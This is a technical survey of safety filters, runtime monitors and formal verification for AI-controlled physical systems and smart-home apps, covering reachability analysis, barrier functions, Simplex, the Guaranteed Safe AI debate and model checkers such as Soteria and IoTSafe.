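The equation holds for a 0.1-second step that starts 0.6 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where the value is 0.1. If the robot brakes fully, it slows to 1.6 m/s and ends the step 0.42 m from the wall, where the value is $0.42 - 0.32 = 0.1$. If it keeps its speed, it ends the step 0.4 m away at 2 m/s, where the value is −0.1. The larger value is 0.1, which is below the present margin of 0.6, so both sides of the equation equal 0.1.

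A robot 0.4 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s is already in the unsafe set, although it has not touched anything, because even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. A check that measured only distance would show 40 centimetres of free space. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this difference between margin and value. The value is never larger than the margin, so it can be written as the margin minus a correction for the robot's motion, which in this example is $v^2/8$.

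Now suppose 1.5 seconds pass between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes engage. The robot covers another 3 m in that time, so it needs 3.5 m in all to stop. Doubling the braking force would save 0.25 m, while halving the delay would save 1.5 m. If the delay were the 18.56 seconds per call measured for GPT-6 Astra, the robot would need more than 37 m, which is longer than almost any home.

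### What happens between two checks

A "least restrictive" filter intervenes as late as possible. It lets the agent do anything while $V$ is positive and takes over when $V$ reaches zero. The mathematics assumes that the filter can react at any instant, but a real controller acts at intervals. Borquez points out that a robot can be outside the unsafe set at one check and inside it at the next, when it is too late for the filter to help.

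Engineers often handle this by adding a safety margin that they tune by hand. Borquez instead computes the margin from the motion model. The method finds every state from which the worst possible command and the worst disturbance could lead into the unsafe set before the next check, and the filter takes over in all of those states. If the robot in front of the wall has a top speed of 2 m/s and the filter checks every 0.4 seconds, the robot may travel 0.8 m before the next check, so the filter has to start braking 1.3 m from the wall.

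Borquez tested the method in simulation on a robot that moved at a constant 0.3 m/s between four round obstacles and could only steer. In an illustrated run with 0.2 seconds between updates, the robot hit an obstacle when the filter used the ordinary boundary and avoided it when the filter used the expanded one. The robot moves only 6 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so even a short gap can matter. The simulation gave the filter the robot's exact position and an exact motion model, apart from a small bounded disturbance. A real filter would need a further margin for errors in both.

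### How fast the grid grows

For the braking robot, a formula gives the value. For most systems no formula is known, and the standard method stores $V$ at the points of a grid. With 100 points for each quantity, the grid for $n$ quantities has $100^n$ points:

| Quantities | Example | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance and speed of the braking robot | $10^4$ | 40 kilobytes |
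| 3 | Position and heading on a floor | $10^6$ | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | Position and velocity on a floor | $10^8$ | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | Position and velocity in the air | $10^{12}$ | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | The same, with tilt and rotation | $10^{24}$ | 4 trillion terabytes |

The computer also has to try several actions at every point in every round. Borquez's robot has three quantities, and its grid has 5.1 million points. Oh and colleagues consider grids infeasible for real robots for this reason. Derajić adds that recomputing the value for every newly observed environment takes too long for a moving robot, and trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance. With another source of training data, this approach extends to systems with up to 13 quantities. But a trained network can be wrong in places, so the proof no longer covers it automatically.

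The computation is easier for homes when devices do not affect each other. The freezer's temperature and the tank's level can then have separate grids with 200 points in total, instead of a joint grid with 10,000. A robot's position and speed cannot be separated like this. Somebody has to establish that the home devices are independent before using separate grids.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function offers a way to keep a system safe without computing the complete unsafe set. It is a function $b$ on the states that is negative everywhere in the failure set and for which some action always satisfies

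$$b(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s)$$

for a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In other words, the system can always avoid losing more than the fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining safety in one step. If $b$ starts at zero or above and every action satisfies the condition, $b$ can never become negative. The filter looks one step ahead and changes the agent's command as little as the condition requires.

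For the braking robot, $b = d - v^2/8$ works. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\alpha = 0.1$, a robot 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s has $b = 1.0$, so the next value must be at least 0.9. Keeping the speed would reduce $b$ to 0.8, while full braking would keep it at 1.0. Braking at 1.9 m/s² is just enough to keep it at 0.9. The filter starts to slow the robot gently at 2.5 m, whereas a least restrictive filter would do nothing until about half a metre from the wall and then brake at full strength.

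Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive in the racing simulator to compare a barrier-based filter with a conventional last-moment filter and with no help. The barrier-based filter improved safety and satisfaction over no help. It also gave drivers a greater sense of control and comfort than the conventional filter, and was at least as safe. Because the filter used a learned value function, its safety was tested but not proven.

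There is no general method for finding $b$ for complicated systems. A poor choice is safe but treats many harmless states as forbidden. As Oh and colleagues note, a smooth Hamilton-Jacobi value function is itself a barrier function for the largest possible safe set, but computing it requires the grid again. Most barrier filters also need an equation for how the system responds to commands. The gentle correction is useful only for commands that come in degrees, such as braking. A door lock or pill dispenser has no halfway command, so the filter can do little more than allow or refuse.

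### Simplex and the fallback controller

Simplex, an arrangement that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switch between them. The advanced controller, here the AI agent, runs as long as the fallback controller could still rescue the system. The switch therefore requires only the set of states from which the fallback can recover, not an analysis of the agent.

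That region is usually smaller than the region outside the unsafe set, because a simple controller is rarely the best possible one. If the robot's fallback controller brakes at only 2 m/s² to avoid spilling its load, it needs 1 m to stop. The switch must act at 1 m, even though the strongest braking could stop the robot in 0.5 m.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a variant called *black-box Simplex*, which checks only the next few steps. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable region, the fallback takes over on the next step. This is attractive for language models because nobody has to predict what the agent will do over the following hour.

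The scheme depends on a fallback that leads to a safe state. For the robot this means stopping, and for the tank it means closing the valve. For the heater on a freezing night, switching off would cause harm, so the fallback has to be something like the thermostat above, which keeps the room within known limits. A drone in flight cannot safely stop its motors either. The dispenser is harder still, because releasing nothing is safe for an hour, but after a day it may endanger a patient who depends on the medicine.

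*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends a related division of labour, in which the model acts as a slow supervisor that changes targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and a fast, certified controller does the rest. If a call to the model times out, the fast controller keeps the last setting. With this division, braking does not wait for the model, so the model's delay no longer adds 3 m to the stopping distance.

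Du and Chan also outline a possible proof. If the fast controller tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are likely to stay below some size, the error in the system's behaviour should stay limited too. They call this a design template rather than a theorem. Its weak point is the assumption about the model's errors, since a malfunctioning model may output 80 degrees as easily as 22. Allowing only settings between 16 and 24 degrees would enforce a bound, whatever the model outputs. Du and Chan found that most of the field lacks formal proofs of stability, and that more capable models often came with weaker guarantees.

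### ModelPlex: testing whether the proof still applies

A safety proof for the braking robot does not apply to a robot whose brakes have worn out. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014 to detect this kind of mismatch between a model and the real system. It takes a hybrid model that has already been proved safe and derives formulas that a computer can evaluate on sensor readings while the system runs, along with a proof that the formulas are correct.

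Before a proposed command runs, one kind of formula checks whether the proof allows it. Another checks whether the modelled system could have moved from one reading to the next. If it could, the proof still covers the real system at that point. If not, a fallback controller should take over. The difficult reasoning happens in advance, so the runtime check needs only arithmetic.

Suppose the robot brakes fully for 0.1 seconds. The model predicts that it slows from 2.0 to 1.6 m/s, but its measured speed is 1.9 m/s. The floor may be wet, and the monitor correctly detects that the model no longer fits. But at a braking rate of 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop. If it began to brake 0.5 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s despite the alarm.

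A monitor of this kind can therefore reveal a wrong assumption too late to act on it. Designers can address this by building the uncertainty into the model beforehand. If the model allows any braking rate from 1 to 4 m/s², the filter starts braking at 2 m, and the proof also covers a wet floor. However, the robot then slows down early on dry floors too. The monitor also relies on its sensors, so a faulty reading can hide a real deviation or raise a false alarm. It can't test a quantity that the model leaves out, such as the condition of the food in the freezer.

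### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from robots and thermostats to advanced AI in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system as having three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification within the model. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible.

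Their main argument is that tests cannot establish safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car's first million trouble-free miles are good evidence about the next million only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

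Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's main critics, replies that engineers' models produce estimates, and that nobody has proved the real-world safety of any machine now in use. Dickson cites the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal tools to search the design of its landing computer exhaustively for errors. Their result covered the design's logic, but not the descent itself or even the possibility of a broken transistor in the computer. On this view, a proof applies to symbols, and somebody still has to show that the symbols match the world.

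Dickson adds several practical difficulties. Ruling out some of the most feared dangers, such as an engineered virus, would require a model of the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions, and nobody can collect that data. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine also has no easy way to confirm that it describes the machine they have.

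Part of the disagreement is about what the proposal promises. Dickson describes its supporters as hoping for a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the position paper does not rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. The paper's definition supports this answer. But a limit on a probability is only as reliable as the model it comes from, so the correction does not resolve Dickson's first objection.

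Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, answers that objection more directly by arguing that a model can be true without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. It also needs less data about the starting conditions, because it only has to set limits on what the outcome could be.

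In the freezer example, suppose nobody knows the exact value of the constant $\tau$, which measures how well the cabinet holds the cold, but tests show that it is at least 10 hours. By the formula given earlier, the contents then take at least 6.4 hours to reach 0 °C in a room at 20 °C, so a check that restores the power after six hours does not need a better value of $\tau$. If somebody leaves the door open, however, $\tau$ drops far below 10 hours and the guarantee no longer holds. Choosing a cautious value for a known quantity is fairly easy, but it is harder to know which events, such as an open door, to include.

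Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other critic Ammann answers at length, attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says proofs about the biological effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks there is a cautious shortcut. Infection could be ruled out by testing each protein of a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this test would also forbid some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods. Steve Omohundro, another author of the proposal, commented that a synthesis machine could refuse every sequence not on an approved list. That turns a question about biology into one about the machine, but people then have to judge the safety of each sequence on the list.

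In a response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and objected that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection would work against anyone who claimed that the proof alone was enough, but it fails against a conditional guarantee. A proof about the robot assumes a certain braking rate, and a ModelPlex-style monitor tests that assumption.

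His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that supporters limit the method to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but speak of a need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann does limit the scope to domains with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers the method unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

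That limit affects some actions in the example home but not others. The physics of heaters, tanks, freezers and brakes is well known, and a cautious model of each needs only a few quantities. But whether it is safe to unlock the front door depends on who is outside and what they intend, and none of the methods above provides an equation for that. Dickson's examples of viruses and misinformation are therefore weak evidence against a check on a water valve. It would be equally weak to cite a proof about the valve as evidence that anyone can contain a general AI system.

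### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest attempt to implement the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, and one of its aims was to show AI controlling real physical systems with quantitative guarantees.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, and moved £18 million to the tools for building and checking formal models. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

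The programme later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and says the earlier projects will run to their scheduled end. In one of those projects, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

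Nothing in these explanations suggests that ARIA gave up on modelling the physical world because the modelling had failed. But the change means that the programme will produce less evidence on the question that divides Dickson and Ammann. A proof about a firewall concerns software, where the critics already accept that formal methods work. The precedent Ammann cites in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also concerns software. Verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, but nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

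The thesis also comes closer to the critics on two points. It says that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. It also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof concerns the system actually in use, which was Dickson's objection about the machine in the room.

By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed that cybersecurity funding was still available, some theory projects were under way and others had closed. The programme ends in late 2027. The thesis still lists industrial process control, water treatment and robots that work among people as possible later uses. Ammann leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027.

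## Model checking of smart-home programs, and the physical couplings it missed

Around 2018, researchers studying smart homes worked from program code rather than the physical equations used in the last section. Most chose Samsung's SmartThings, a platform that runs small apps and publishes the source code of many of them. A typical app waits for an event from one device, such as "smoke detected", and sends a command to another. Developers write these apps without coordinating with each other, and a resident may install several at different times.

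A model checker is a program that searches the states of a finite model for a path that violates a specification. If it finds one, it prints the path as a counterexample. If it explores every reachable state and finds none, the model satisfies the specification. The hard part is turning the code into a model small enough to explore.

### How Soteria builds its model

Soteria (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) is a tool that does this automatically for SmartThings apps. (An unrelated planner from 2026 has the same name.) It first reduces an app to the devices it may use, the events it waits for, and the functions that each event starts. From these it builds a state model $(Q, \Sigma, \delta)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ the set of transition labels, and $\delta$ the function that gives the next state.

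A state is one combination of values for the devices' attributes. The paper's leak detector has a sensor that reads wet or dry and a valve that is open or closed, so its model has four states. The app closes the valve when the sensor reports water. Soteria therefore adds a transition from "dry, open" to "wet, closed" and labels it "water detected".

Numeric attributes would make such a model too large. Another app in the paper controls a thermostat with 45 settings and reads a power meter with 100 levels, which gives 4,500 combinations. Soteria traces the thermostat setting backwards through the code to find where it comes from. The only source is a constant, 68 °F, so the model needs just two cases for the thermostat, "68" and "anything else". The app also switches an outlet off when power use is above 50 and on when it is below 5, and Soteria attaches those conditions to the transitions.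 After this reduction, the models of the 35 official apps in the study had 36 states on average and 180 at most.

To check several apps together, Soteria forms every combination of their device attributes, counting a shared device only once, and copies each app's transitions into the joint model. It passes the result to NuSMV, an existing model checker, along with the properties to check. Five properties apply to any app, such as a ban on sending one device conflicting commands in response to one event. Another thirty concern particular devices. For example, the windows must not be open when the heater is on:

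$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{heater on} \wedge \text{window open})$$

The leak detector shows why apps need to be checked together. A second app opens the same valve to feed the sprinklers when it detects a fire. Each app works correctly alone, but when both run, the sprinklers wet the floor and the leak detector shuts off their water while the fire is still burning.

### Violations in real apps

Celik and colleagues ran Soteria on 65 apps. It found ten violations in nine of the 30 user-contributed apps, and none in the 35 official ones, which Samsung had reviewed by hand. The researchers then checked 28 groups of apps that a resident might install together, and found eleven more violations in three of the groups. In one group, changing the home's mode (from "home" to "away", say) switched off devices including the security system, the smoke detector and the heater. Building a model with 180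 states took about 17 seconds, and checking a property took milliseconds.

The researchers confirmed each reported violation by reading the code, but a user may want the behaviour that counts as a violation. They asked on the SmartThings forum whether the flagged behaviour was a fault, and eight users answered. Soteria had flagged an app that sounds the flood alarm when there is no water, but one user said he used his flood sensor this way at Christmas to learn when his trees needed watering.

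*IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) accounts for device failures and residents' mistakes in setting up apps, both of which Soteria leaves out. Its checker tries sensor events in every order, up to a fixed number of events. It also tries each event and command with the device offline or the message lost. With 150 apps in 76 configurations and 45 properties, it found 147 violations, 12 of them due to failures. In one case, the app that should have locked the front door never ran because a motion sensor had failed. None of the apps checked whether a device had carried out its command.

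Seven student volunteers supplied 70 of the 76 configurations. One app controls "a space heater or window air conditioner", and five of the seven volunteers connected it to both. In a warm room, the app would have switched on the heater and the air conditioner together.

The search becomes slow as the number of events grows. For a system of five apps and ten devices, six events took about 7 seconds, ten took nearly six hours, and eleven took more than 23 hours. To save memory, the checker stores a short code for each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a code, the search may skip one of them. When IotSan finds no violations, that is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model has none.

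### A heater and a window that share no variable

In the sprinkler example, the sprinklers trigger the leak detector by putting water on the floor, but Soteria's model does not represent that water. The model lets the sensor report a leak at any time and for any reason, and the conflict appears because both apps command the same valve. The example therefore does not show that these tools handle physical effects.

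Suppose the resident of the example home installs a motorised window and a rule that opens it when the room is above 20 °C. It is 0 °C outside, and the thermostat from the last section switches the heater on at 18 °C and off at 21 °C. The thermostat and the window have separate sensors, and neither rule sets anything that the other reads, so the code contains no link between them.

The room does link them. About 1.8 hours after the heater starts, the temperature reaches 20 degrees and the window opens. Until then the room was warming towards 30 degrees. If the open window triples the rate at which heat escapes, the equation for the room becomes

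$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 3 - 0.3\,T$$

and the temperature now drifts towards 10 degrees. It never reaches 21, so the heater runs all night with the window open. An effect of this kind, in which one device acts on another through the environment, is a physical coupling.

IotSan would probably miss it. Before searching, the tool groups pieces of app code, putting two together if one produces an event that the other waits for, or if they can produce conflicting events. The heater rule produces "switched on" and the window rule waits for a temperature, so they land in separate groups and no search covers both. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model how a heater warms a room. They argue that the search covers such changes implicitly because it tries every order of sensor readings, but that only helps with rules in the same group.

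Soteria has a property about heaters and windows, so it could catch the problem if somebody checked the two rules together. Its model doesn't restrict sensor readings, so a reading above 20 can follow "heater on". This means the model includes all the real couplings but also many that don't exist, and Soteria would report a violation even if the heater were in the garage or too weak to warm the room to 20 degrees.

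Reducing numbers to a few cases also loses information about physical state. The "68" in Soteria's thermostat model is a setting, and the room may be at any temperature. In the example home, reducing the room temperature to four cases (divided at 18, 20 and 21 degrees) and the tank level to "full" and "not full" would shrink the model from 2,161,602 states to 4,176. But in the simplified tank from an earlier section, the valve had to start closing at level 2 to prevent a spill at level 5. The level at which it must start closing depends on how slowly it closes, and need not appear in any app. A model with only "full" and "not full" treats levels 2 and 4 as the same state, although if the valve is open, a spill is still avoidable at level 2 and certain at level 4.

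### Rules with delays and a room that warms slowly

Soteria and IotSan both model each piece of app code as finishing before the next one starts. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) gives an example of what this misses. One rule turns on a curling iron ten minutes after the user comes home, and another turns it off when the user leaves. If the user leaves after five minutes, the "off" command comes first and the iron heats up in an empty house. Some delays come from the platform rather than the rule. IFTTT, a service that links devices from different makers, usually took one or two minutes to react to an event and sometimes as long as 15.

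TAPInspector adds timers to the model and separates attributes that change at once, such as light, from those that change slowly, such as temperature and humidity. If a model of the example home let the heater take the room from 18 degrees to above 21 in a single step, the window would open and the heater would switch off at the same moment, which looks harmless. TAPInspector makes the temperature pass through each value used in a rule, so the window opens at 20 while the heater is still on. With delays in the model, it can also check liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as "after the room falls below 8 °C, it eventually warms up again".

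Yu and Liu specified by hand how long a room takes to change temperature. In their list, a heater brings any room to 25 °C in ten minutes, and an open window brings it to the outdoor temperature in ten minutes. The thermostat in the example home needs 1.8 hours to raise the temperature by two degrees. Whether a delayed rule runs too late depends on these times, so a violation found with one set of times may not occur in a room that warms or cools at a different rate.

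| | Soteria | IotSan | TAPInspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 65 | 150 | 1,108, mostly one-line IFTTT rules |
| Combinations checked | 28 groups | 76 configurations | 204 groups |
| Properties | 35 | 45 | 67 |
| Reported size of the models | Up to 180 states per app | Running times instead of state counts | 31 rules per group on average |
| Violations | 10 in single apps, 11 more in groups | 147 | 533 |

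The totals in the last row are not comparable with each other, and none of them measures how many dangers exist in people's homes. Yu and Liu drew their groups at random from related apps, chose the users' settings at random within plausible ranges, and deliberately plugged some devices into the wrong outlets. Those wrong connections account for 61 violations. Another 136 are duplicated commands, which matter for a pill dispenser but not for a lamp.

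They also checked 30 of the groups by hand. TAPInspector had flagged 86.4% of the faulty rules, and 88.6% of the rules it flagged were faulty. Seven of the faulty rules it missed involved physical effects that were not on the list. For example, an air conditioner dries the air as well as cooling it, but the list included only the cooling.

### Switching devices on to see what happens

An app's code doesn't show which sensors a heater will warm. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, looked for likely couplings in the apps' descriptions. If one app acts on temperature and another responds to it, their tool, IoTMon, links the two. It found 162 such chains among 185 official SmartThings apps and rated 37 of the chains highly risky. But a heater may not affect a temperature sensor at all if they are in different rooms.

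*IoTSafe* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) tested the couplings on real equipment. It starts with a list of possible couplings from the code. It records how much each sensor's readings fluctuate when nothing is happening, then switches on one device and waits for the sensors to report. If a reading changes by more than its usual fluctuation, the system records a coupling. The sensors reported temperature only every 8 or 15 minutes, so a full test took hours. The system therefore tested devices in parallel when they were in different rooms or affected different quantities, which cut the test of a three-room apartment with 21 apps from 215 minutes to 120.

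In that apartment, analysis of the apps had suggested 130 couplings. The tests found 39, including 17 that were not on the original list. The stove warmed the temperature sensor, the television affected the light sensor, and the robot vacuum set off the motion detector. The vacuum could help a burglar if an app switches the home's mode to "someone is in" whenever it detects movement, because that can disable a rule that keeps the windows shut while the home is empty.

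The paper counts 91 of the 130 suggested couplings as false by subtracting the 39 confirmed couplings from 130. But 17 of those 39 were not among the suggestions, so only 22 suggestions can have been right, and the other 108 were wrong. A safety check that relied on the 130 suggestions would have blocked many harmless commands and still missed almost half of the real couplings.

Ding and colleagues excluded devices such as locks and sprinklers from IoTSafe's tests because operating them could be dangerous, and they stopped tests that took a room outside a safe range. They note that testing this way can miss couplings such as a toaster setting off a smoke alarm. For excluded devices, IoTSafe asks the resident or learns from everyday use. Testing works well for a heater, since the room cools down again afterwards, but it is a poor method for irreversible actions because the first test may cause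 an accident that can't be undone.

### Predicting the temperature

IoTSafe also predicts what a device will do next. For temperature, its basic model is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,\Delta t}{\beta}$$

where $P$ is the heating power, $\Delta t$ the time and $\beta$ a constant for the room, which the system fits to its test data. In a sample record from the paper, a heater raises the temperature from 70 to 73 °F in 20 minutes. At that rate the room would reach 80 °F after another 47 minutes. The straight line ignores that a room loses more heat as it warms, so it should become less accurate over longer periods. The average error was 1.0 °F for predictions 15 minutes ahead, 1.5 °F for 30 minutes and 3.3 °F for 45.

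Prediction matters because a room keeps warming after the heater is off, much as water kept flowing into the tank after the close command. In one trial, the researchers installed a malicious app that kept the heaters on, and a safety rule was supposed to switch them off above 80 °F (about 27 °C). Without prediction, the rule acted about 11 minutes late, at 82.4 °F, and the room kept warming to 84 °F and could stay hot for 75 minutes. With prediction, the system switched the heaters off 18 minutes ahead and avoided the high temperature.

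Ding and colleagues report an accuracy of about 96% for such warnings. Of 170 sensor reports, 55 were above 80 °F, and IoTSafe predicted 49 of those (89%) in advance. The 96% figure is 53 of 55, which includes four warnings that came up to three minutes late. That delay hardly matters when a room is slightly too warm, but a warning about an irreversible action has to come before the action, so 89% is the relevant figure.

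The system also made eight errors on the 115 reports at or below 80 °F. The paper labels them false negatives, but since those reports were not risky, they must be false alarms, a rate of 7%. Counting the late warnings, about one warning in eight was false. In a smaller test in a single room, the system predicted 15 of 16 risky situations. It missed one in which the window was open while the heater was running, because their combined effect was harder to predict.

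The predictions don't account for the weather, the season or the people in the home. The accuracy figures all come from a few test rooms and mostly concern temperature, which changes slowly enough to leave time for a correction.

### Combining physical models before a search

Devices that are harmless alone may cause trouble together. Suppose one appliance can warm the example home by 15 degrees and another by 12. With 0 °C outside, neither alone would trigger the rule that opens the window at 20 degrees, but together they would take the room towards 27. Testing each device separately shows that both warm the sensor, but finding the problem also requires adding up their effects.

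*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) introduces IoTSeer, a tool that does this with hybrid automata, which combine modes and equations as described in the last section. IoTSeer builds one automaton for each physical quantity that a command affects, such as heat or sound, and one for each sensor's measurement. It then joins them into a model of the whole home and fits the model to recordings from the devices. The fitting accounts for where the devices are placed, which TAPInspector's list of warming times could not do.

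A computer cannot list all the states of such a model, so IoTSeer uses falsification, in which an optimisation program searches for a run of the apps that violates a policy. If it finds one, IoTSeer reports which apps and physical quantities caused the violation. A failed search does not prove that the apps comply with the policy, because the program may have missed a violation. Soteria gives a stronger guarantee because it checks every state of its model, but IoTSeer's model represents the room more accurately.

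Ozmen (2024) reports a trial of IoTSeer in a real home with six sensors, 14 actuators and 39 apps. The actuators included an oven, a dryer, a robot vacuum and a smart lock. IoTSeer identified 16 distinct policy violations.

### Why fixed rules made this possible

Each of these tools had the apps' rules before its analysis began, so Soteria could trace the number 68 to a line of code, and IotSan could identify which apps might trigger each other. A counterexample shows that the rules can produce a forbidden state in the model. If the tool finds no path to such a state, that result holds only under the model's assumptions, and a coupling that the model leaves out may still cause harm in the room.

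Even with ordinary apps, the code does not cover every command. *MAVERICK* (Mazhar, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that commands can also come from outside services whose code is secret, or from somebody pressing a switch. With a language-model agent, the code covers far fewer commands, because the agent composes them as it goes.

If a model checker lets the agent send any command, the property "the door must be locked when nobody is home" fails in one step, because the agent could send "unlock". The checker would report the same failure for a careful agent and a reckless one. A shield is more useful here because it is based on an analysis of the home instead of the program that controls it.

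Another option is to run a language model and watch what it does. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used older models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to play the residents of a simulated home. The model receives the time, the temperature and humidity readings and the state of seven devices, then chooses a setting for each device. A separate program checks the results against ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together, but each run tests only the choices the model made in that run.

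One of the sample answers the researchers gave the models to imitate also shows why such a check should have its own record of the physical state. The answer turns the heater on because the temperature is 0 °C, then leaves the air conditioning off because it is "already" 16 °C.

The older tools can still check some of what an agent produces. Agents in smart homes can create automations as well as send commands, and an automation is a fixed rule once written. If a resident asks for fresh air whenever the bedroom gets warm, and the agent writes a rule that opens the window above 20 degrees, a model checker can test that rule together with the thermostat's before either runs. It cannot do this when the agent opens the window directly, based on a conversation.

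Measured couplings also remain useful, because a heater warms the room the same way no matter what switches it on. A runtime check for an agent could start from the 39 couplings measured in IoTSafe's apartment, but it would still need evidence about the locks and sprinklers that the researchers considered too risky to test.

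## Experiments on recovering from unsafe or half-finished device actions

A smart home can still fail after a model checker has approved its rules, because a bolt can jam or a command can get lost. Databases handle similar failures by undoing the completed part of a transaction. Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups tried to give smart homes a similar way to undo actions, and all of them encountered actions that no command can undo.

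### When an app's record stops matching the device

Many smart-home apps keep their own record of a device's state, mainly because reading the record instead of querying the device saves the device's battery. *Transactuations* (Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) describes an app that switches on exhaust fans when the carbon dioxide level is high. The app sends the command "on" and sets its record, "active", to true. It sends "on" again only if "active" is false. If the first command is lost, the fans stay off but "active" is still true, so the app does not try again while the level stays high.

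The researchers looked for this kind of weakness in the code of 147 SmartThings apps and 35 apps for OpenHAB, an open-source platform. They traced every place where a failed reading or command could leave a note or another device in the wrong state. Failures could cause unintended effects in 67 of the SmartThings apps and 32 of the OpenHAB apps, or 54% of the total. The effects included a fire alarm that never rings and a door left unlocked in an empty home. The researchers didn't run the apps for this count, so it measures how common the weakness is, not how often it causes trouble. In one real case, the logs of a SmartThings customer quoted in the paper recorded burglars moving through the house while the alarm stayed silent.

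Their remedy, the transactuation, is a block of code with database-style undo for its notes but not for its devices. A system called Relacs first runs the block without sending any commands, to check that it can finish and does not conflict with another block. It sends the commands only after this check succeeds, then waits for acknowledgements. The developer decides whether all, any or none of the commands must succeed for the notes to change. Suppose a block locks three doors and then marks the home as safe, but one lock does not acknowledge its command. Relacs restores the earlier mark and runs the developer's code for failures, but the two doors that did lock stay locked. Sengupta and colleagues chose this limit because people may already have noticed a physical change, and some changes, such as dispensing water, can't be undone.

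Relacs can still record the wrong state if a device carries out a command but its acknowledgement is lost, because Relacs then treats the command as failed and restores the earlier record. Sengupta and colleagues suggest choosing whichever value is safer, so an app that is unsure whether the alarm rang would ring it again. For the pill dispenser in the example home, it is usually safer to assume the command worked and record the dose as dispensed until somebody has checked the tray.

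The experiments used ten apps rewritten as transactuations and simulated devices with delays measured on real ones. Messages were dropped on purpose. Depending on the failure, Relacs restored the notes, kept dependent commands in order or notified the user. Without failures, the apps took 1.5 times as long as versions with no protection. Detecting a failure took longer still. The real door lock had taken up to 9.8 seconds to respond, so Relacs had to wait ten seconds before concluding that a lock command had failed.

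### Running a routine as one unit

A routine is a list of commands for several devices, such as "close the window, then turn on the air conditioning". *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that tries to carry out either the whole list or none of it. SafeHome also keeps routines from interfering with each other. In one example of interference from the paper, a Monday-night routine opens the garage, sends a robotic bin out to the driveway and closes the garage again. If the resident starts a "good night" routine partway through, the garage door may come down on the bin.

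People in a home notice the intermediate steps of a routine, so SafeHome offers a choice of "visibility models", which differ in how much routines may overlap:

| Model | What may run at the same time | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (usual practice) | Anything | May be a mixture that no order of the routines would produce |
| Global strict | One routine only | Matches some order of the routines |
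| Partitioned strict | Routines that share no device | Matches some order of the routines |
| Eventual | Routines that share devices too, if a valid order remains | Matches some order of the routines |

Suppose two people each start a routine that makes coffee and then pancakes. Under the partitioned strict model, the second person waits until the first has both. Under the eventual model, the second coffee can brew while the first pancakes cook. But the eventual model only constrains the final state, and some harm happens before then. In a home with weak wiring, running a dishwasher and a dryer together can cut the power even though both finish in an acceptable state, and only the global strict model prevents this.

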